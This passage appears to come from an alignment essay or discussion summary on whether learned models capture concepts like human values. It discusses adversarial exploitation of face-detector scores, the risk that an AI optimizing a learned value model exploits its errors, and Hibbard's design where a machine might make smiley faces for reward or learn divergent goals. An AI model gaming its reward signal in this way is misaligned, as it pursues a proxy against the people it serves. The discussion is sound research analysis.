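Grace's examples are good evidence that networks can represent complicated concepts, as are detectors that find faces in varied new photographs. The failures of the LFW/CIFAR-10 classifier would be weak evidence against this, because they could result from having only two sources of images. But faces are an easy case because people can supply millions of correctly labelled examples, which they can't do for the consequences of untried plans.

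Experiments on face detectors most directly test whether a score stays accurate when a search tries hard to maximize it. They show that a detector can perform well on ordinary photographs and still give high scores to images that look nothing like faces. Adversarial training makes this weakness harder to exploit but has not eliminated it. A machine that searched for high scores from a learned model of human values could run into the same problem. The risk depends on how the machine uses the score, since a system that generates typical plans is much less likely to exploit the score's errors than one that looks for the highest-scoring plan.

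Whether a machine would act on a concept it has learned is a separate question, and the participants disagreed about whether this had always been Yudkowsky's concern. Some recalled years of explaining that an AI would understand human values but not care about them. Others cited the statement in *Magical Categories* that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning that people can't convey the boundaries of a concept like "good" through examples. Better learning would help with that problem, but it wouldn't by itself make a machine care about human values.

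Experiments on face detectors can't settle whether a machine that can tell a smiley face from a happy person would still make smiley faces, because a detector only outputs a score and has no goals. In Hibbard's design, developers deliberately connect the recogniser's score to the machine's reward, so the machine might make smiley faces anyway because they earn that reward. It might also learn goals that differ from the reward, a possibility that Jenner and Treutlein raised too. To find out, researchers would have to train systems that choose actions and observe what they do when the score and the intended goal conflict.
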